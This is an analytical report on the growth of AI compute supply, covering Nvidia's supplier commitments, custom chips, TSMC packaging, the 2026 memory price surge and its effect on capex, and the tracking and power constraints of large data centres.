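Under these commitments, Nvidia would owe its suppliers for parts even if customers cancelled orders in a bust, so it would have a strong reason to keep building chips and sell them for less. It could halve its prices and still make a gross margin of about 50%. Customers could then get the same amount of compute for half the money. Nvidia might choose to protect its prices instead, or persuade suppliers to delay deliveries, in which case fewer chips would reach the market.

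Nvidia would also have less money to spare than its margin suggests, because it has promised to help some customers pay. It has $32 billion of agreements that guarantee neoclouds a minimum rental income and give Nvidia a share of anything above that minimum. Its other guarantees could cost up to $118 billion, including $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia could lose a large customer and have to cover some of OpenAI's obligations at the same time.

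### How custom chips change prices and supply

Google and Amazon get cheaper compute from their own chips mainly because they pay their suppliers smaller margins. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $20,000 at a 75% gross margin and $12,500 at 60%. If buyers switched a quarter of their purchases from the higher price to the lower one, they would spend 9% less for the same number of equally powerful chips. Spending on chips and Nvidia's revenue can therefore both fall even if buyers get the same amount of compute.

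Competition could also push down Nvidia's prices. When an analyst asked Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, whether the company would accept lower margins to defend its market share, she largely sidestepped the question. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the current quarter, but it attributes this to the rising cost of parts for orders it had already priced, so the fall is not yet evidence of a price war.

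Having more chip designers also makes the supply of compute less dependent on any one product. If a fault delayed Rubin, Google could still take delivery of TPUs. Google has also diversified its own suppliers by hiring MediaTek to develop some TPUs alongside Broadcom, as TrendForce reported in 2025. Hiring two suppliers doesn't guarantee that both will deliver. Broadcom is shipping its version of the eighth-generation TPU before MediaTek ships its own, although MediaTek's project started earlier, according to Tan's remarks in Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

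Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on TSMC. When TSMC is running at full capacity, a larger order from Google can leave less room for Nvidia. We therefore need the total across designers to judge whether growth in the world's supply of compute has sped up or slowed. The doubling of TPU shipments or a weak quarter at Nvidia would not be enough evidence by itself.

### Wafers and packaging

TSMC's work on an accelerator has two main steps. The company first prints circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, and cuts the wafers into processors called dies. Each Blackwell GPU contains two dies, so the 3 million GPUs that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025 needed 6 million dies.

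The other step is advanced packaging. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit side by side on a layer of wiring fine enough to carry far more data than an ordinary circuit board could. TSMC then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the server.

Packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than dies, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. One likely reason is that TSMC also makes advanced dies for phones and personal computers, so it can shift some of that capacity to AI chips when orders change. Most phone chips don't need this kind of packaging, so there were fewer existing lines to reassign. Analysts can also use packaging orders to forecast chip output. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used Amazon's share of TSMC's packaging capacity to predict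 that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, which is consistent with the total Amazon later published.

The number of finished chips gives a rough idea of how much capacity has grown. Nvidia and Google together sold about 1.6 million accelerators in the third quarter of 2024. If networking still brings in 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and its average GPU sells for $40,000–50,000, Nvidia sold 1.8–2.2 million GPUs in the latest quarter. Adding Google's TPUs brings the total to 2.6–3.0 million accelerators, up 60–85% in two years, while the compute sold by all designers probably grew about sixfold.

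Most of the growth in compute came from more powerful chips rather than from more chips. TSMC still had to expand packaging by more than the growth in the number of chips, because each package now holds more silicon and memory. If designers can no longer make each chip much more powerful, TSMC and its rivals will have to add packaging lines far more quickly to keep compute growing at the same rate.

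Nvidia is already paying companies other than TSMC to expand. It has packaging agreements with SPIL and Amkor, and has also signed up Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Kinsus, Ibiden and Unimicron, most of which supply substrates. Kress said that demand still exceeds supply and that Nvidia might pay suppliers in advance so they can build faster. Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the 2028 financial year from 70% to 75%, partly because it expects to secure more manufacturing capacity.

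Those deals could ease a shortage of packaging, but they won't produce more dies. If packaging grows quickly enough, dies could become the next limit, and new wafer factories take years to build. TSMC also makes most of its advanced dies in Taiwan, so a war there could cut off the supply to nearly every chip designer at once.

### Capacity to run agents

H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed, so they can leave out other large improvements. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, 76% more than the H100, but Epoch AI counts both as one H100-equivalent. The extra memory matters a great deal for AI agents, though little for some calculations.

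An agent works through a task in many steps and has to keep track of what it has already read and done. The server usually keeps this material in memory so that it doesn't have to reprocess it at each step. Memory size therefore limits how many agents a server can run at once, and memory speed limits how quickly each one can write. Large models also run across many chips, which spend time waiting if the connections between them are slow.

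In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index, which adds memory and the connections between chips to its comparison of hardware. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. The average unit of compute therefore became about 77% better at running agents.

Recent chips have improved in the ways the index measures. Nvidia added about 100 gigabytes of memory to its Blackwell chips in a mid-generation upgrade and sells most of them in racks that link 72 GPUs. Google's TPU 8i also has more memory and bandwidth than the TPU v7.

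The index makes a capacity shortage look less likely. The number of tokens that Google's developer services process has grown a little over fourfold in a year, slightly more slowly than the world's capacity to run agents. But the earlier proxies for token demand grew about tenfold, which would still outpace that capacity.

A shift towards chips with more memory could also make a compute slowdown less harmful, because labs could run more agents without adding arithmetic capacity. Research would get part of this benefit, since labs now train models partly by having them attempt long tasks. The shift would help less with training that depends mainly on arithmetic, and it would require more high-bandwidth memory, the supply of which was already limiting production in 2025.

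## Memory prices and what a dollar of spending buys

Besides high-bandwidth memory (HBM), data centres use two main kinds of memory, ordinary DRAM and NAND flash. Ordinary DRAM, mostly DDR5 and LPDDR5X, holds data for the CPUs, the server's general-purpose processors. NAND flash, the storage in solid-state drives, is slower but keeps its contents when the power is off. All three kinds became scarce in 2026. Buyers paid several times as much for ordinary DRAM and NAND as a year earlier, so part of the rise in AI spending bought no extra compute.

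### How HBM takes capacity from ordinary DRAM

HBM and ordinary DRAM start on the same production lines, where a manufacturer prints memory circuits on silicon wafers. HBM then needs extra steps:

1. The manufacturer etches thousands of tiny holes through each die and fills them with metal to make vertical wires.
2. It grinds the dies thin and stacks eight, twelve or sixteen of them on a base die, which exchanges data with the accelerator.
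3. It bonds the layers, tests the stack and sends it for packaging with the accelerator.

The vertical wires let a stack move far more data per second than an ordinary memory chip. But the wires and their circuits take up silicon that could have stored data, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. If a manufacturer adds each of twelve layers successfully 98% of the time, only 78% of its stacks will work.

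TechInsights' *Memory Market Outlook* estimates that a wafer yields roughly a quarter as many bits of HBM as of DDR5. A DDR5 factory that moved a fifth of its wafers to HBM would produce 15% fewer bits in total.

HBM's higher price used to make up for that loss. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e sold for more than four times as much per bit as DDR5, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025), so a wafer earned about the same either way. Since then, ordinary DRAM has become much more expensive. The average price of all DRAM reached $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, and the newest type of HBM, HBM4, is heading towards $4, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. At a price ratio of four to one, HBM would have to sell for about $7.60 per gigabit to earn as much per wafer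 as memory at the average price. Unless HBM prices rise a lot, manufacturers have good reason to move wafers back to DDR5.

Ordinary DRAM can cost an AI developer more than HBM. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks have 1.5 terabytes of DRAM for each CPU, nearly three times as much as the previous generation, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). At the average price, 1.5 terabytes costs about $23,000. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks have one CPU for every two GPUs (TrendForce, 2026), so the DRAM costs more than $11,000 per GPU. The 288 gigabytes of HBM on a Rubin GPU would cost about $9,200 even at $4 per gigabit.

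### DRAM revenue and prices in 2026

The revenue figures below come from three Evertiq articles, *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The contract prices come from a fourth Evertiq article, *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). All four report estimates by the market research firm TrendForce.

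| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change on previous quarter | Change in server DDR5 contract price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $41.4bn | – | – |
| Fourth, 2025 | $53.6bn | +29% | – |
| First, 2026 | $97.0bn | +81% | +93–98% |
| Second, 2026 | $154.7bn | +60% | +53–58% |
| Third, 2026 | $192.6bn | +24.5% | +13–18% |

Server DRAM prices had already risen 64% in the second half of 2025. With all these increases compounded, a server memory module cost nearly six times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in mid-2025. HBM4 contract prices didn't change between the second and third quarters. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter.

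Three companies collect most of this money. Samsung had 38% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, SK hynix 29% and Micron 21%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese maker, had 9%. SK hynix's share had dropped to 25% in the second quarter because HBM makes up a larger share of its sales than of its rivals' sales, and HBM prices had not kept up with those of other DRAM.

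Counterpoint Research reports that DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter. It also reports that shipments, measured in bits, rose about 4%, but press accounts disagree about the period this covers. 조, in *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성*, treats it as growth over a year, while IT之家 gives it as growth over the previous quarter.

The quarterly reading is almost certainly right. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* reported that the company's DRAM shipments rose about 10% in that quarter alone. GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soared up to 50% in Q4* reported that Counterpoint had projected 24% growth in DRAM production in 2026. If shipments grew by 20–24% over the year, the average price rose about 3.8- or 3.9-fold, rather than the 4.5-fold implied by growth of only 4%. Higher prices account for most of the extra revenue either way,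 but buyers got noticeably more than 4% extra memory.

A small shortage was enough to cause these increases. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) estimates that DRAM supply fell short of demand by 1–2% in 2026. A cloud company that has paid for a building and accelerators will pay a very high price for the last part it needs to switch them on. Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) reports SK hynix's claim that demand for its HBM is twice what it can deliver, but customers often ask for more than they need during a shortage.

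### Phones and PCs

Phone and PC makers can't outbid hyperscalers. TechRadar reports that smartphone shipments fell 20% in the year to the third quarter, to their lowest third-quarter level since 2012, and that PC shipments fell from 78.5 million to 62.7 million. Phones cost about 20% more in shops. Even Samsung's phone business lost money because of memory costs, although the company as a whole made a record operating profit that quarter.

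This has eased the shortage for AI. TrendForce estimates that HBM and RDIMMs, a common type of server memory module, will take 51% of DRAM bits in 2026. If manufacturers moved a tenth of the remaining bits to these products, supply for servers would rise by about a tenth. TrendForce expects phone and notebook shipments to fall again in 2027, which would free up more memory. However, factories can't switch every production line to HBM.

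### Contracts that run for years

Memory makers used to sell mostly at prices they renegotiated every few months, but they now have long-term agreements for much of their output. In the table, the SK hynix terms come from SK hynix (2026), Micron's from TechRadar, and the other two companies' from UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*.

| Supplier | Main product under contract | What customers have reserved |
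|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | DRAM, HBM and NAND | Over half of capacity for 2027 and 2028, for 14 customers |
| Micron | DRAM, HBM and NAND | 26 agreements, covering over 35% of expected revenue through 2030 |
| SanDisk | NAND | About two thirds of shipments in its 2028 financial year, worth at least $93.9bn |
| Kioxia | NAND | All capacity for 2027 and over half of shipments in 2028 |

SK hynix also told investors that its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029. That claim includes sales the company is still negotiating, so the signed contracts are better evidence.

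SK hynix's contracts typically last five years and keep the price within a range agreed with the customer. TrendForce estimates that price ceilings in long-term agreements cover nearly half of DRAM purchases, and gives this as one reason price rises are slowing. Large cloud companies signed many of these agreements, so smaller buyers probably bear more of any further increase.

Micron's contracts are take-or-pay, so customers must pay for the agreed amount even if they don't want it. But the $32 billion of customer commitments behind the contracts looks small compared with 35% of Micron's revenue, which would be about $76 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate of $54 billion. If $32 billion is all that customers have put at risk, a buyer in serious trouble might abandon its contract or force Micron to renegotiate.

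### When new supply arrives

Memory manufacturers need a cleanroom, a huge hall with filtered air and steady floors, before they can install machines. TrendForce (2025) found in November that only Samsung and SK hynix had room to expand their DRAM lines, and only slightly, so extra investment would add little supply in 2026. Manufacturers have since increased output from existing factories by printing smaller circuits and switching between products less often.

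The next additions should come roughly in this order:

- SK hynix plans to have its M15X plant, which makes HBM, at full capacity by the end of 2026, and to bring the first phase of its Yongin site into full operation in 2027.
- Micron's first new factory in Idaho should start producing wafers in mid-2027.
- TrendForce expects new DRAM factories to increase production meaningfully in the second half of 2027 and to contribute substantial output in 2028.

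Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, also expects the new supply in late 2027 or 2028, and points out that memory booms have always ended when new supply arrived. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. It has an interest in customers believing that, but it is right that HBM will absorb many of the new wafers.

Chinese makers could add supply sooner. CXMT's revenue almost doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $14.6 billion, and the company plans to use a stock-market listing to expand and enter the HBM market, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM Revenue Surges to Near $100 Billion Mark in Q1 2026*. Because American rules restrict sales of advanced HBM to China, Chinese accelerator designers would be likely first customers. CXMT can also help Western AI companies indirectly, by selling ordinary DRAM to phone and PC makers that would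 otherwise compete for Samsung's. In NAND, China's Yangtze Memory shipped about 50% more bits than a year earlier and now has 16% of world shipments.

Analysts disagree about whether NAND supply will stay tight throughout 2027. TrendForce expects new factories and weak consumer demand to loosen the market in the second half of the year, while Counterpoint expects supply to stay tight because most new capacity will arrive in 2029 or later. These forecasts matter less for AI than the DRAM forecasts do, because NAND is the smaller market.

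### Why capex overstates the growth of compute

TrendForce projects that the capex of large cloud companies will rise 50% in 2027, and that the share they spend on DRAM and NAND will rise from 47% to 68%. The projection appears in DRAMeXchange's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), published by TrendForce's memory research service. From a base of 100, it implies the following:

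| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 47 | 102 | +117% |
| Everything else | 53 | 48 | −9% |
| Total capex | 100 | 150 | +50% |

On a literal reading of these figures, companies would spend 50% more in total but less on processors, networking, buildings and power equipment combined. Compute growth could then slow even during a spending boom.

TrendForce doesn't say whether it counts the HBM inside accelerators that cloud companies buy from Nvidia and others. It almost certainly does, because it specifically cites HBM prices as a cause of the rising share, and cloud companies buy most of their HBM inside accelerators. The total would be even harder to reach without HBM.

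Projected spending on memory cannot exceed total memory sales. In August, TrendForce estimated that nine large American and Chinese companies would have combined capex of $887 billion in 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). Applying the two shares gives memory spending of about $417 billion in 2026 and $904 billion in 2027. The table compares those amounts with two forecasts of worldwide memory sales, one by TrendForce, reported in udn's *TrendForce：估2027年全球記憶體產值1.28兆美元 年增44%*, and one by Gartner (2026).

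| Forecast | World memory revenue, 2026 | Nine companies' share | World memory revenue, 2027 | Nine companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, May | $889bn | 47% | $1,283bn | 70% |
| Gartner, August | $837bn | 50% | $1,076bn | 84% |

On TrendForce's figures, everyone else's spending on memory would have to fall by a fifth in 2027, even though prices would be higher. That would be very hard on phone and PC makers, neoclouds and ordinary businesses, but it is possible. Both forecasts also look too low. Samsung's $28 billion of NAND revenue in the third quarter was 27.9% of the market, according to udn's *集邦：第3季全球前五大NAND品牌營收季增25.2% Kioxia重回第三名*, so the whole NAND market was worth about $100 billion that quarter. Combined NAND and DRAM revenue was already running at $1.17 trillion a year, more than Gartner forecasts for 2027.

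The projection also leaves too little revenue for the rest of the server. TrendForce expects worldwide revenue from servers of all kinds to reach about $1.14 trillion in 2027, based on figures in udn's *研調：2027年 CSP 資本支出總額破1.5兆美元 AI 伺服器產值年增90%*. If $904 billion of that were memory for nine buyers, only about $230 billion would be left for all other parts of the world's servers. That is less than Nvidia's gross profit on data-centre products, which is already running at about $320 billion a year. Some of the memory goes into separate storage systems, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

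TrendForce also expects AI server shipments to rise by almost 36% in 2027. If the nine companies' purchases grew at that rate while their non-memory spending fell 9%, the non-memory cost of each server, including its share of the building, would have to fall by a third. However, Nvidia plans to raise its prices.

So 68% is probably too high, and 47% may be too. Macquarie, an Australian bank, puts memory at about a third of current spending on AI data centres, according to udn's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026). Bernstein's older breakdown gave memory makers only 3 or 4 cents of each dollar. If that amount rose sixfold, as server DRAM prices have, it would be 16–20% of a larger total, not counting the extra memory in new servers. Microsoft linked about $25 billion, or 13%, of a $190 billion spending outlook to higher component costs, according to Evertiq's *AI boom pushes hyperscaler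 CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026* (2026). That seems low if memory took 47% of the budget after its price tripled, unless most of that memory was HBM.

A more moderate calculation starts from Macquarie's third:

1. In 2026 a budget of 100 buys one bundle of equipment, with 33 going on memory and 67 on everything else.
2. Suppose memory costs 40% more on average in 2027. Ordinary DRAM would cost about a quarter more even if its price stopped rising at the end of 2026, and TrendForce thinks HBM contract prices could rise by 70–140%.
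3. The same bundle then costs 33 × 1.4 + 67, or about 113.
4. A budget of 150 buys 150 ÷ 113, or 1.33 bundles.

Companies would thus spend 50% more and get 33% more equipment, which is close to the growth TrendForce forecasts in AI server shipments. If accelerators also deliver 30% more compute per dollar, leaving aside memory prices, the compute that companies add each year would grow 1.7-fold. With stable memory prices, it would nearly double. TrendForce's projection, taken literally, would give only 1.2-fold growth. Nvidia's sales forecast implies growth of 2.3- to 2.6-fold, faster than any of these.

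In October TrendForce raised its forecast for capex growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, citing higher server prices, higher quotes for scarce components, and suppliers who demand payment in advance. None of these means that companies will get more machines. Advance payments may help suppliers expand, but they also lengthen the gap between spending and receiving the compute.

### Using less memory per machine

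Spending more can't fully solve a shortage of memory bits. TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow 27% in 2027. For the compute added each year to keep growing 2.5-fold, each bit would have to support about twice as much computing power as the year before.

Some of this is feasible. Rubin GPUs carry the same 288 gigabytes of HBM as Nvidia's last Blackwell chips but do far more arithmetic. Hwang (2026) reports in *Memory Price Tracker July 2026* that buyers are also fitting less memory to each CPU so that they can switch servers on sooner, and that they intend to add more later. TrendForce suggests that designers could put less HBM in future AI chips, or build chips with a particular model wired permanently into the silicon.

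Each of these choices protects growth in H100-equivalents but could slow growth in the world's capacity to run agents, which depends heavily on memory.

### Earlier booms and gluts

Memory prices swing more than most other chip prices. Factories cost billions and take years to build, so supply can't increase quickly when demand rises. Then several companies' new factories open at about the same time. Once a factory exists, its owner usually keeps it running through a glut because most of the money is already spent.

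The boom that peaked in 2018 is the closest precedent, because cloud data centres drove it too. Server memory reached about $1 per gigabit. Cloud companies then paused buying and used up their stocks, and prices collapsed in 2019. Another glut followed when demand for PCs and phones faded after the pandemic, and all three large makers lost money on memory in 2023. Manufacturers cut production, and DRAM revenue rose by nearly 30% from the third quarter of that year to the fourth (I-Connect007's *DRAM Industry Sees Nearly 30% Revenue Growth in 4Q23*).

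The present boom is far larger. Before late 2025, DRAM prices had never risen by much more than 35% in a quarter, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*. They rose by 53–58% in the fourth quarter of 2025, and server DDR5 prices nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026.

Forecasters did not foresee how sharply memory prices would rise. In November 2024 TrendForce expected DRAM prices to fall, partly because Chinese makers were expanding (Blocks and Files, *Global DRAM market up almost 14% in Q3*, 2024). Quarterly DRAM revenue has since risen more than sevenfold. As late as October 2025 TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 18–23% that quarter, but they rose more than twice as much. Today's forecasts of scarcity in 2028 and beyond also deserve caution, especially as most come from companies that sell memory or from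 analysts who rely on those companies' plans.

MS Hwang of Counterpoint thinks stricter control of investment could change the memory cycle. The long contracts should also help, because they give manufacturers a better idea of how much to build. But neither would protect manufacturers from a large fall in AI demand, since they are building most of the new factories for AI customers.

### Memory prices in a bust

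Memory prices could fall a long way. SK hynix's operating profit was 80% of its revenue in the third quarter, so it could cut prices by almost 80% before it lost money. That would take the average DRAM price from $1.90 to about $0.38 per gigabit, still above the $0.20–0.30 of earlier years. If a shortage of 1–2% helped push prices up nearly fourfold, a modest surplus could bring them down quickly.

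Cheaper memory would make up for part of a cut in spending. Suppose companies cut capex by 30% and the price of everything except memory stays the same:

| Fall in memory price | Change in equipment bought if memory was 33% of capex | If memory was 47% |
|---|---|---|
| None | −30% | −30% |
| 30% | −22% | −19% |
| 60% | −13% | −3% |
| 80% | −5% | +12% |

If memory makes up a third of capex and its price falls by 60%, a 30% cut in spending would reduce the amount of equipment companies buy by only 13%. The fall in capex would then overstate the slowdown in compute, just as growth in capex overstates the growth of compute while memory prices are rising.

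Long-term contracts would delay the benefit of cheaper memory. If half of purchases kept their old price and the other half became 60% cheaper, the average price would fall by only 30%. Nvidia also has multi-year memory contracts, which account for much of the $390 billion it has promised its suppliers. It might keep charging customers for expensive memory until those contracts ran out or its suppliers agreed to change them. Phone and PC makers would also start buying again as memory got cheaper, which would limit the fall in prices.

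The effect of a bust on memory prices would depend on when it happened. In early 2027 there would be little new capacity to add to a surplus, and manufacturers could still postpone some of their planned factories, which could leave memory scarce again when AI spending recovered. SK hynix says it will adjust the size and timing of its investment to demand. By 2028 several new factories should be running and their owners would have a strong incentive to keep selling, so a bust then would probably give the surviving AI developers cheaper memory.

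## Data-centre construction and electricity

Chips and memory need a building to house them and electricity to run them. Outsiders can check this part of the build-out more easily than most because large data centres are visible in satellite images.

### How researchers track construction

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company statements and satellite images. It distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse by its rows of cooling units, its backup generators and the substation that links it to the grid. Images taken over time show when builders clear the land, finish the roofs and install the cooling.

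Permits add details that satellite images don't show. Diesel generators and gas turbines normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often lists the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner. Grid operators also publish some information about large new users of electricity.

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a good idea of a site's power:

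1. Count the cooling units and measure their fans.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a model fitted to hundreds of commercial products.
3. Subtract an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting. This leaves the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers.
4. Work out which chips the owner was buying at the time, and convert the power into H100-equivalents.

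One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow listed in a permit (144,480 gallons a minute).

The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much. It expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Opening dates are partly guesswork, because Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after it gets a roof, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. By early December 2026, the database covered about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30–79%.

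### The largest site

In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for compute in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus. The trend rests on only ten observations. When the researchers varied the data at random within its likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

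The record for power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, according to Epoch AI. Together, the two trends imply that compute per watt at the largest sites grows by about 40% a year.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis held the record in late November 2026, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. Extending the June trend to that date gives 1.45 million, so the record was still on trend.

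The largest data centre will probably fall behind the growth trend in 2027. In June Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of that year. Google's Goodnight would then overtake it in October 2027 (2.0 million), followed by the developer QTS's Cedar Rapids site in November (3.5 million) and Meta's Hyperion at the start of 2028 (3.7 million). Epoch AI describes this as a return to the trend, although the central trend line would have reached about 5.3 million by then.

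On 30 October Epoch AI cut its projection for the finished Cedar Rapids site from 3.67 million to 2.25 million (*AI data centers updates*). It left the site's projected power unchanged but replaced many of the expected Rubin chips with older Blackwell ones. The return to trend now depends mostly on Hyperion.

If the largest data-centre site stopped getting bigger for a time, compute growth wouldn't necessarily slow. Companies can build more sites of the same size, and developers have already trained models across several linked campuses on a smaller scale.

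### Announced capacity and capacity in service

Announcements run far ahead of construction:

| What the figure counts | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Requests to connect to the American grid, January 2026 | about 1,000 |
| Announced American AI campuses of at least 1 GW, August 2026 | 138.5 |
| AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks worldwide, late November 2026 | 20.4 |

The first figure comes from TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a summary of an interview, and the second from Keenable's *138.5 announced gigawatts* (2026), an unofficial census. Both are rough, because a developer can request connections in several places for one project, and Keenable counts each campus at its full planned size, however far off completion is. If Epoch AI's sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute and use a similar share of its power, the world has about 44 gigawatts in service. The announced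 American campuses alone would total about three times that.

Sites already under construction are a better test of whether builders deliver. The next table compares Epoch AI's June projections with what was running in late November, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Site | Projected in June | Running in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1.1 by 1 July | 1.48 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 1.0 by 1 November | 1.02 |
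| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 0.82 by 21 June | 0.82 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 1.0 by 1 October | 0.77 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 0.74 by 14 June | 0.77 |
| Cedar Rapids (QTS) | 0.99 by 15 November | less than 0.77 |

New Carlisle reached its projected size on 19 October, four months late. Prometheus has barely grown since May. Cedar Rapids was due to open with almost a million H100-equivalents, but it was not among the five largest sites. Epoch AI's log shows Abilene reaching its projected size on exactly the projected day, but that date may be a forecast, because software generates the log from a database that includes forecast dates.

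Colossus 2 made up for much of this. The six sites together had at least 86% of their projected compute, and the first five had 4% more than projected. So delays of several months were common at individual sites but had little effect on the total. This is a fairly easy test, though, because Epoch AI includes only projects that have broken ground and have a good chance of completion.

The number of sites that reached a gigawatt is a stricter test. Quartz (2026) reported in May that five would do so during the year, each with a different operator. These are probably the five largest in Epoch AI's list. If cooling and other equipment add 20–40% to a site's power, Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene had passed a gigawatt by late November. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta had only about 0.8 gigawatts each, with a month left in the year.

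Some delays appear in company accounts before they are visible in overhead images. Fitzgerald reports late third-party deliveries at Microsoft, which cut the company's 2026 capex plan by $5 billion, enough to pay for about 0.11 gigawatts of capacity. The cut is small for Microsoft, but it shows that spending can fall because a company can't get the capacity it wants.

A delay doesn't mean a project has failed. Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025. The site is now the largest planned anywhere, at 2,263 megawatts by mid-2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

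### From the grid to the chips

*Grid connection* is usually the first obstacle. Before a large data centre or power plant can connect, the grid operator has to study how it would change the flow of electricity and whether the network needs upgrades, and there is a long backlog of these studies. The median wait for a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months more recently, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. The article argues that America has enough energy but too few connections. The wait for a data centre may be different, but slow connections for power plants also limit how much electricity grid operators can promise to new customers.

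*Transformers and switchgear* change the voltage of the electricity and route it safely around the site. Their makers could build more factories, but *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that such factories take decades to pay for themselves. At normal profit margins, a new factory makes sense only if demand from AI lasts 10–30 years. Makers who suspect a bubble therefore have good reason not to expand, even while customers are queuing.

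*Gas turbines* let a company generate its own power while it waits for a grid connection. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes how xAI used them to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days. But there is now a queue for turbines too, according to Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially*. Large plants also take longer to build than a few turbines take to install. Epoch AI found that the largest American power plants had taken two to six years to build, and assumed two to three years for a plant that serves AI.

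On-site generation could replace grid power altogether. The largest campuses proposed in 2025 would build and run their own off-grid power systems, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Gas is the main option for now because nuclear plants take years to build, solar panels produce nothing at night, and today's batteries run down after a few hours.

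*Flexible use* needs the least new equipment. The grid has to be large enough for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so it has spare capacity at other times. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, all at peak times, the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. That cut equals switching everything off for 22 hours a year. He adds that data centres would already do this if it were easy. A training run that uses thousands of chips at once is hard to interrupt, although a company could move some of its other work to a different site.

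### Can companies pay to avoid the queue?

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (December 2025) argued that many people in AI were overstating how much a lack of power would hold America back. Electricity is cheap compared with the chips it runs, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford expensive power.

The table gives rough yearly costs for a one-gigawatt site, using the earlier model in which such a site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. It calculates transformer and generator costs by applying Bernstein's cost shares to a $44 billion site, then spreads those costs over 20 years without interest.

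| What the owner does | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|
| Switches off for 0.25% of the year | $0.02bn |
| Pays double for transformers | $0.11bn |
| Pays double for generators and turbines | $0.13bn |
| Pays double for electricity | $0.6bn |
| Leaves the finished site idle | $7.9bn |

To avoid leaving chips idle for a year, a data-centre owner could afford to pay about three times the normal electricity price for six years. This estimate somewhat overstates the cost of waiting, because a company that expects a delay can order its chips later, though it would still lose a year of revenue.

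The argument is convincing for a single company but weaker for the industry as a whole, because paying more moves one buyer up the queue without producing another turbine. Data centres could gain at the expense of other buyers, such as utilities, much as they outbid phone makers for memory. For total supply to grow, turbine and transformer makers would have to expand, and buyers may have to pay enough for a new factory to earn back its cost in a few years rather than decades.

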